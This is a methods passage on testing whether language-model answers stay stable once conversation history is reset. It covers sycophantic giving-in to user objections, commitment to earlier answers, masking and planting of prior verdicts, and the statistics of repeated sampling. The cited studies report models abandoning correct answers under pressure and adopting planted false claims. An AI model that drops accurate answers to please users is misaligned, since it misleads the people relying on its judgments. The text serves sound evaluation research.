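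With naming held constant, Llama 3.1 8B gave in less often to an early objection than to a late one on multiple-choice questions, by 33.1 points. Qwen2.5-3B also gave in less often to the early objection, by 14.3 points, but Qwen3-4B gave in more often, by 20.2 points. Having already answered therefore made only Qwen3-4B less likely to give in. This does not show that the other two lack a commitment effect, because a late objection also rejects the answer the model has just given. An early one can't do that, so the two conditions differ in more than the presence of an answer.

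### How sure the model was beforehand

Repeated fresh answers can show whether a model that gives in to a user had a stable judgment to begin with. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times in separate contexts. In a new conversation, the model then chose among four options, and the user suggested a fifth, which was always wrong. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched to the fifth option 13.9% of the time if its fresh answers had all agreed and 29.9% if they had not. For Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions, the rates were 7.0% and 77.2%.

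Guo and colleagues call a switch after unanimous fresh answers "pure sycophancy" and attribute the additional switching to uncertainty. The first label is a little too strong, because 50 identical answers are compatible with a chance of up to about 6% that the model would choose something else. A random wrong suggestion also isn't good evidence, even when the model is uncertain. But the experiment shows that a challenge test includes both questions the model answers consistently and questions it guesses at, in proportions that differ between models. GPT-5.4 gave differing fresh answers to about 10% of the economics questions and almost half of the business questions.

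Unanimous answers are not the whole story either, because two equally confident answers may differ in how well they survive new text. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, took up this idea. For a statement P that the model believes, they define:

stability of P = share of other statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t

Here x is any statement in the test set that the model does not reject, and t is the lowest probability at which the model counts as believing a statement. The probabilities come from a probe, a small classifier trained to recognize statements as true, false or neither from the internal states of 12 open-weight models. This measures whether a belief holds given the model's other beliefs, which agreement among fresh answers does not.

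Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs that were equally probable but not equally stable, and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. The probability of the model's first answer moved more for the less stable belief in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic (83.3%). The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations. The measure may help predict which answers a conversation will disturb, but so far only weakly. It also doesn't show whether a disturbance is good or bad, since a false belief that resists all counterevidence would score very high.

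### Separating the user's words from the model's

The teacher can narrow down why the two grades differ by masking the B+ in the conversation history. If the model then usually gives an A−, as it does in a clean context, the earlier B+ probably caused the difference. If it still gives a B+, the cause is probably something the teacher wrote. To separate the effect of information from that of pressure, the teacher can then remove the complaints but keep the remark that the class had only twenty minutes.

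Masking fails when the user's message depends on the hidden text. In one conversation from Huang and colleagues' collection, the model supplied a list of references and the user replied, "The second one is not working." Without the list, no model could identify what to fix. "Are you sure?" has the same problem because it refers to the hidden answer. The user's message can also reveal what was hidden. If the teacher wrote "a B+ seems harsh", masking the model's turn does not hide the grade. The teacher would not have complained if the model had given an A, so the user's messages also depend partly on the model's answers.

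Pasting the missing list into the user's message is a better remedy. It gives the model the information it needs, and the main change is who appears to have written the list, as in Khullar and colleagues' experiments with code. Replacing the replies with summaries worked best for Huang and colleagues, but it would not solve the problem here because a one-sentence summary of a grading reply would probably include the grade.

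The placeholder itself can affect the answer. Huang and colleagues explained it in a system prompt that also told the model to focus only on the user's most recent message. That instruction might improve the answers even if the model could see its old replies, so the comparison is cleaner if both versions include it.

The final question should also have the same wording in every context. "Is the grade fair?" makes no sense in a clean context, so the teacher has to ask for a grade instead, which may change the answer. In Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), *From Fact to Judgment*, models judged either whether a statement was correct or whether a speaker in a short dialogue was correct to make it. Performance changed by 9.24% on average. GPT-4o mini became too agreeable with the speaker and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model became too critical, so a correction that works for one model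 could make another worse.

Even the position of a formatting instruction can affect a model's answers. Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction to reply with a single letter from the user's objection to the original question, changing the wording slightly. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave in to the objection 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. An evaluator who moves or rewords instructions while removing the history can produce a difference unrelated to the earlier answers.

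### Are isolated questions artificial?

People mostly use chatbots in conversations, so an evaluator who removes the conversation may be studying something that rarely happens. Sandhan and colleagues made this objection in their work on personality tests. Tannenbaum goes further and argues that the unit of measurement should be the whole conversation rather than its last message. If a shopper names a budget, rejects one laptop and then asks "Which is better?", nobody could answer without the earlier messages. Tannenbaum adds that an evaluation should shorten or summarize the history the same way the product being evaluated does.

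The objection is right about what users will experience. To predict the grades that a chatbot gives in a long session, the teacher has to test long sessions. But if the teacher wants to use a grade as evidence about the essay, it matters whether the model would have given that grade without having already committed to it, and only a context without the earlier grade can show that. The difference between the grades given with and without that context also shows how the model behaves in conversations.

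A test that includes a history can still be unrealistic. Models in real use don't debate each other for ten rounds about a moral dilemma, and most don't continue from an older chatbot's replies. An in-thread result applies to conversations like the ones tested, so the evaluator has to choose those conversations as carefully as the questions. For some systems, a clean context is more realistic. If a school's software sends each essay in a separate request, students receive grades produced without any history.

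The objection is strongest in cases like the laptop example, where the message can't be understood without the earlier turns. Sending that message alone asks a different question, so the evaluator can learn little about commitment from the answer. A fair comparison would use a prompt that states the budget, the options and the rejected laptop, but leaves out what the model recommended.

### When changing an answer is reasonable

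A model should change its answer in a conversation when it receives relevant facts, a good argument, or a correction that it can check. Whether it should change because of doubt alone depends on who is doubting. Suppose that a model's answers to yes/no questions are right 80% of the time, and that users question 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. After an "Are you sure?", the probability that the answer is right is:

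(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 57%

When a user questions its answer, the model should become less confident but keep the answer. It should switch only if users question wrong answers more than four times as often as right ones. With more than two options, even that ratio may not justify switching. If the probability of the original answer falls to 40% and three others have 20% each, the original is still the best choice. Rechecking the work is often better than either keeping or switching the answer, and a challenge can be a good reason to do it.

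Xie and colleagues challenged only right answers, so standing firm was always correct in their test. A model trained to do well on such a test could learn to ignore every objection. Li, Miao and colleagues say that a model should correct itself when its first answer is wrong, but their test doesn't measure this. An evaluator who wants to distinguish firmness from stubbornness has to challenge wrong answers as well, as Tran did, and count how often the model corrects a wrong answer as well as how often it abandons a right one.

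Sometimes the user needs the model to stay consistent with an earlier turn. A model that has named a variable in a program or a character in a story should keep using that name, even though it might well pick another in a clean context. It should also keep to its choice between two equally good hotels once the user has started planning around one of them. A grade is different, because the student's essay has not changed and repeating the first grade serves no useful purpose.

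## How is a context-reset evaluation run from start to finish?

Suppose the teacher asks the model to pass or fail each of 100 essays and wants to know whether its verdicts are stable judgments. An evaluator can test this by comparing six versions of the conversation, called arms. All six use the same model, essays and final question, and differ only in what comes between the essay and that question.

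### The six arms

The system prompt contains the rubric and one essay. In the ordinary conversation, the teacher asks, "Does this essay pass? Answer yes or no." After the model answers, the teacher mentions that the class had only twenty minutes to write and repeats the question.

| Arm | Between the essay and the final question | Comparison, and what it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer | Nothing | One fresh answer with another: sampling noise |
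| Full history | The first question, the model's answer and the teacher's remark | With fresh answers: the whole history |
| Masked history | The same, with a placeholder instead of the answer | With full history: the model's own answer |
| Planted answer | The same, with the opposite of the model's answer | With full history: whether the model follows the visible answer or its own judgment |
| User's turn | Masked history, plus a sentence in the teacher's message that an earlier review reached the opposite verdict | With planted answer: whose turn the verdict appears in |
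| Neutral summary | One sentence that mentions the twenty minutes and no verdict | With fresh answers: information. With masked history: the form of the conversation, including any pressure |

The evaluator collects 16 fresh answers per essay and uses each one as the first answer of a conversation in the full-history arm. This pairing matters because a commitment effect may not change how often the model says yes. If 12 of the 16 first answers are yes and the model repeats every answer, 12 of the 16 second answers are also yes, and the effect is visible only in how often the second answer matches the first.

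Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran a similar comparison with 48 mathematics problems that a user revealed over several turns. The models saw either the whole conversation or only the user's messages. Mistral-7B solved 3 problems with its own replies in the context and 17 without them, and GPT-4o-mini solved 33 with and 43 without. To test the difference, Şenol counted only the problems that a model solved in one condition but not the other. Mistral solved 16 problems only without its replies and 2 only with them. If the replies made no difference, these two numbers should be about equal.

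In a second study, Şenol replaced conversations of up to 100 turns with a summary computed by a separate program, and accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher than with the full history. The summary removed the replies, shortened the context and supplied the correct intermediate results, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of these changes. The summary in the teacher's experiment should therefore contain only facts that the teacher mentioned.

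### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. For 70 of the 100 essays, the 16 fresh answers are identical. For each of the other 30, they split 12 to 4, so 48 of the 120 possible pairs of answers disagree, or 40%. Averaged over all 100 essays, two fresh answers to the same essay disagree 12% of the time.

In the full-history arm, 48 of the 1,600 second answers differ from the first, or 3%. All 48 changes come from 12 of the divided essays, with four changes each. If the model either copies its first answer with probability r or draws a fresh one, as in the model of repeated answering described earlier, then:

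share changed = (1 − r) × disagreement between fresh answers

3% = (1 − r) × 12%, so r = 1 − 3/12 = 0.75

An evaluator who only repeated the question within conversations would have found 97% agreement and might have called all the verdicts stable.

An interval for r should show how much the estimate could change with another 100 essays of the same kind. To calculate it, the evaluator draws 100 essays at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all the answers for each essay drawn. The evaluator then recalculates r, repeats the procedure 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results. In this example, the interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.86.

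Resampling single calls would treat 16 answers about one essay as if they were about 16 essays. Here it would give an interval of about 0.67 to 0.83, which is too narrow. The error can be larger. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. Intervals that pooled all the runs were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting scores on new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for scores on those 99 problems alone. So if the teacher cares only about these 100 essays, the evaluator should keep the essays fixed and resample the answers within each one.

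Essays may also belong to larger groups. If the 100 essays come from five classes, the evaluator should resample whole classes, but five are too few for a trustworthy interval because this kind of resampling understates the uncertainty when there are few groups (*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, 2026). With a single class, the evaluator cannot estimate from the data how much classes differ.

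### Testing the copying explanation

An r of 0.75 is only an interpretation of two percentages, and results from the masked and planted arms can show that it is wrong. If the visible answer causes the repetition, hiding it should raise the share of changed answers from 3% to about 12%. A rise to 13% would fit that explanation and give nearly the same estimate of r (1 − 3/13 = 0.77). If the share stayed at 3%, something other than the visible answer would be keeping the verdicts the same. If it rose to 25%, the teacher's remark about the twenty minutes would probably have changed some verdicts, and the masked arm would be a better baseline than the fresh answers.

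The planted arm is a harder test. A model that copies with probability 0.75 should also copy an answer it did not give. When it judges afresh instead, it arrives at the planted verdict 12% of the time, because the planted verdict is the opposite of a fresh answer. The prediction is:

share of planted answers kept = 0.75 + 0.25 × 12% = 78%

Suppose the model keeps only 30% of the planted verdicts. Solving the same equation for r then gives 0.20, far outside the interval, probably because the first estimate depends entirely on the 30 divided essays. On the other 70, a fresh judgment gives the same verdict as a copy, so copying can't be detected. The model may copy on borderline essays but reject a planted verdict when the right one is clear to it. Gemma 3 12B did something similar when Kumaran and colleagues planted wrong answers to an easy question about even numbers. The evaluator should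 therefore report the planted results separately for divided and unanimous essays.

The full-history answers also allow a check of the copying model without further runs. The copying model predicts as many changes from yes to no as from no to yes, whatever the mix of essays, because both have probability (1 − r) × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of a fresh yes. If 40 of the 48 changes went from yes to no, either the language model would be more likely to copy an earlier no than an earlier yes, or the second question would be making a no more likely. The masked arm can help to distinguish these two explanations.

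The other check is whether a single r fits all the essays. If r were 0.75 for every essay, about 6 of the 30 divided essays should show no changes in 16 conversations, but in the example 18 do. Retention therefore varies from essay to essay, and 0.75 is an average.

### How many repeats?

The number of repeats depends on whether the evaluator wants to describe single essays or the whole set. After 16 identical answers about one essay, the model could still have up to a 17% chance of giving the other verdict. The evaluator needs 59 identical answers to be 95% confident that this chance is below 5%. Measures that are too unreliable for individuals can still be good enough for averages. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States*, only 31 of 213 measures of callers' emotions and other states met the reliability criteria, but some of the others were still useful in aggregate.

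The sources seem to disagree about how much repeats help when scores are averaged over many cases. On the programming problems, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval for the median model's score by at most 14%, because most of the uncertainty came from which problems the test contained. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends averaging over repeats because sampling noise is usually the larger part of the uncertainty when two models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging reduced the smallest difference that such a comparison could detect from 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

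Both results can be right, because comparing answers to the same questions removes most of the variation in difficulty but leaves the sampling noise. A context-reset evaluation compares arms on the same essays, so repeats should improve its precision more than they improve that of a single score. In the invented example, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for r by roughly a fifth, compared with 29% from doubling the number of essays.

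A pilot with two or three answers per essay is usually enough to estimate both kinds of variation. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* then gives the most economical number of repeats for estimating an average score:

repeats = √[(variance within cases / variance between cases) × (cost of a new case / cost of a call)]

If the ratio of variances is 0.28, as in the paper, and a new case costs 100 times as much as a call, the best number of repeats per case is about five. If the teacher already has many essays, new cases cost little and fewer repeats make sense. Lin describes another option, continuing until the interval reaches a width chosen in advance. The decision to stop must depend only on that width, because an evaluator who stops when the result looks interesting will find too many false effects.

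### Choices that can spoil the comparison

Temperature changes both percentages. If a model answers yes 75% of the time at temperature 1, it answers yes 97.5% of the time at temperature 0.3, and the disagreement between two fresh answers falls from 37.5% to 4.9%. At temperature 0, there may be too little disagreement to estimate r usefully. The evaluator should run every arm at the temperature the teacher will use.

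A difference in wording between arms can look like an effect of context. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, persuaded models to accept false answers and then tested whether they recovered. In the original comparison, the fresh prompt told the model to answer from its own knowledge, while the prompt with the history used different words. A corrected experiment on 46 such conversations with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, kept the final question the same:

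| History before the final question | Correct answers (of 46) |
|---|---|
| Full conversation, including the false answer | 16 |
| First question and the model's original correct answer | 32 |
| First question and a neutral acknowledgment | 42 |
| None | 41 |

The large gap between the full conversation and the neutral acknowledgment remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The neutral acknowledgment gave almost the same result as an empty history, which suggests that a placeholder can be harmless. Equivalent experiments on a Qwen and a DeepSeek model found no significant differences after the correction.

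The final question must also make sense in a clean context. The evaluator can check that a reader would fully understand it without any earlier turn, which is the rule Huang and colleagues used to identify self-contained requests. The evaluator should also check whether the order of the words "yes or no" affects the answer. Armstrong averaged every result over two system prompts that listed the answers in opposite orders.

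Models can sometimes recognize planted text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games, and inserted replies that argued for the choice a model normally rejects. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9–35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never disowned text it had written. It often returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion. In a separate test, the researchers' software had added hidden tags to earlier messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue.

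A planted one-word verdict has little style that could reveal the model didn't write it, but it can still be a verdict the model would never give. For the divided essays, the evaluator can avoid this by planting one of the model's own minority answers, as Huang and Zhang did with moral verdicts. The unanimous essays have no minority answer to plant. To test whether planting itself affects the results, the evaluator can insert the model's usual verdict by the same method and check that it has the same effect as a verdict the model actually gave.

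Moving a verdict to the user's turn can make it more persuasive. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues, 2026) presented false claims to models in several ways. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted a claim in 0.1% of later turns when the claim appeared as its own earlier answer, and in 23.5% when the user cited a scientific paper for it. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the turn, because citing a paper also lends the claim authority.

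Naming an author can itself affect a model's answers. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found that positions on moral dilemmas generally influenced models more when the prompt described them as the model's own earlier answers. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when the prompt attributed a counterargument to the model itself than when the argument was anonymous. The teacher's message should therefore mention only "an earlier review". An evaluator interested in authorship can add arms with different author labels.

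### Memory, files and model versions

The evaluator should send requests through an API, with stored conversations, retrieval and any automatic prompt rewriting switched off, and save each request exactly as sent. An agent that can open files needs a new working folder for every conversation. A simple test for leaks is to put a nonsense word in one conversation and ask for it in the next.

If the evaluator collects the fresh answers on Monday and the in-thread answers on Friday, a model update on Wednesday can look like a commitment effect. Running the arms in random order, essay by essay, spreads any change over all of them. The evaluator should also request an exact model version rather than a general name, and record the date of every call. Providers can still change the software that runs a model without renaming it, so Żatuchin recommends comparing early answers with late ones.

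A model that gives identical output within one run can still give different results in another, even on the researchers' own computers. Dutta and colleagues first got 7 correct answers out of 46 from Llama with the full history, but 16 when they reran the test under corrected settings. Within the second run, they repeated 276 requests three times each and got identical output every time.

### What to fix in advance and what to report

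Before the main run, the evaluator should write down the essays, prompts, model version, temperature, number of repeats and method of analysis. The evaluator should also choose one main comparison, which here is full against masked history. With six arms and several ways to divide the essays, some difference will probably look significant by chance. Lin recommends correcting for the number of planned tests and labelling everything else as exploratory.

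The plan also needs a definition of "no difference", because a non-significant result may only mean the sample was small. Shnaidman counted a model as restored to its clean-context behaviour only if it met five numerical limits. For example, the average probability of the wrong answer had to be within 0.025 of its clean value, and accuracy could be at most 0.010 lower. By that standard, a neutral summary restored 11 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. The teacher might reasonably count two arms as matching if the whole interval for their difference lies within 5 percentage points of zero.

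Some replies will be neither yes nor no. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, nine models gave no valid answer to 13.32% of questionnaire items, even after retries. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest rate, at 37.81%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest, at 1.94%. The evaluator should set the number of retries beforehand and count the remaining non-answers as a third outcome, because dropping them could hide an effect of the conversation history. In Şenol's experiment, for instance, part of Mistral's loss came from replies that still asked for more information after the user had supplied everything.

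The report should give the number of yes, no and invalid answers for every essay in every arm, so that readers can recalculate r and see which essays received divided answers. It should also include the exact prompts, the dates, the settings, the raw replies and any departures from the plan.

### Cost and prefix caching

Six arms with 100 essays and 16 repeats require 9,600 calls. If the rubric has 5,000 tokens, the essay 1,000 and the rest of the conversation about 100, the input totals about 59 million tokens. All 96 calls for an essay begin with the same 6,000 tokens, so prefix caching, the discount described earlier for repeated opening text, saves most of the cost. If stored text is billed at a tenth of the normal price, the input for the whole experiment costs the same as 7.3 million full-price tokens, about an eighth of the original amount.

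The calls for one essay should follow each other closely, because providers keep the cached text only for a limited time. Prefix caching does not affect the independence of the answers, since the model still generates each one anew, but software that stores and reuses whole replies does. Lin suggests adding a unique identifier to each prompt to avoid this, but an identifier at the beginning would also prevent prefix caching. Switching off the storage of replies is better, because it leaves the prompt unchanged.

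Some interfaces report the probabilities of the possible answers, so one call measures how likely yes and no are in a given context, and the evaluator needs few repeats. Wang and Koch read the probabilities directly for seven models and drew 20 answers each time from Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which they were not available. This method does not work for models that reason at length before they answer, because the probabilities depend on the reasoning the model happens to produce. Their reasoning may also cost more than the input, and caching does not reduce that cost. An evaluator with a small budget can run only the first three arms, which are enough to estimate r and test it by masking.

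### From results to conclusions

More than one row of this table can apply to the same experiment, and different groups of essays may fall into different rows.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Fresh answers agree, and full-history and masked answers match them | The verdicts are stable, and this conversation does not change them. They may still be wrong. |
| Fresh answers agree, but the model usually keeps a planted opposite verdict | The fresh verdicts are stable, but agreement within a conversation is poor evidence for any verdict. |
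| Fresh and masked answers vary, but full-history answers repeat the first one | There is a commitment effect, and the model has no stable judgment on the divided essays. |
| Masked answers also repeat the hidden first answer | The visible answer is not the cause. The teacher's messages may reveal it, or software may be returning stored replies. |
| Masked and summary answers both shift away from the fresh ones in the same way | Information in the history changed the verdicts, perhaps rightly. |
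| Masked answers shift, but summary answers do not | The form of the conversation matters, for example its wording, pressure or length. |
| A planted verdict has more effect in the model's turn than in the teacher's | The model gives extra weight to answers that appear to be its own. |
| A planted verdict has the same effect in either turn | The model follows verdicts in its context, with no sign of a preference for its own. |
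| The intervals are too wide to show either a difference or a match | None. The evaluator needs more essays or more repeats. |

These results don't justify automatically replacing an in-thread answer with a fresh one. Dutta and colleagues tested such a rule on two small models. Whenever a model reversed its answer, the software asked the question in two fresh contexts, returned their answer if they agreed, and otherwise gave none. The rule reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 conversations to 0. In another 200 conversations, where the user's correction was right, it reduced correct final answers from 163 to 0 because the fresh contexts did not contain the correction.
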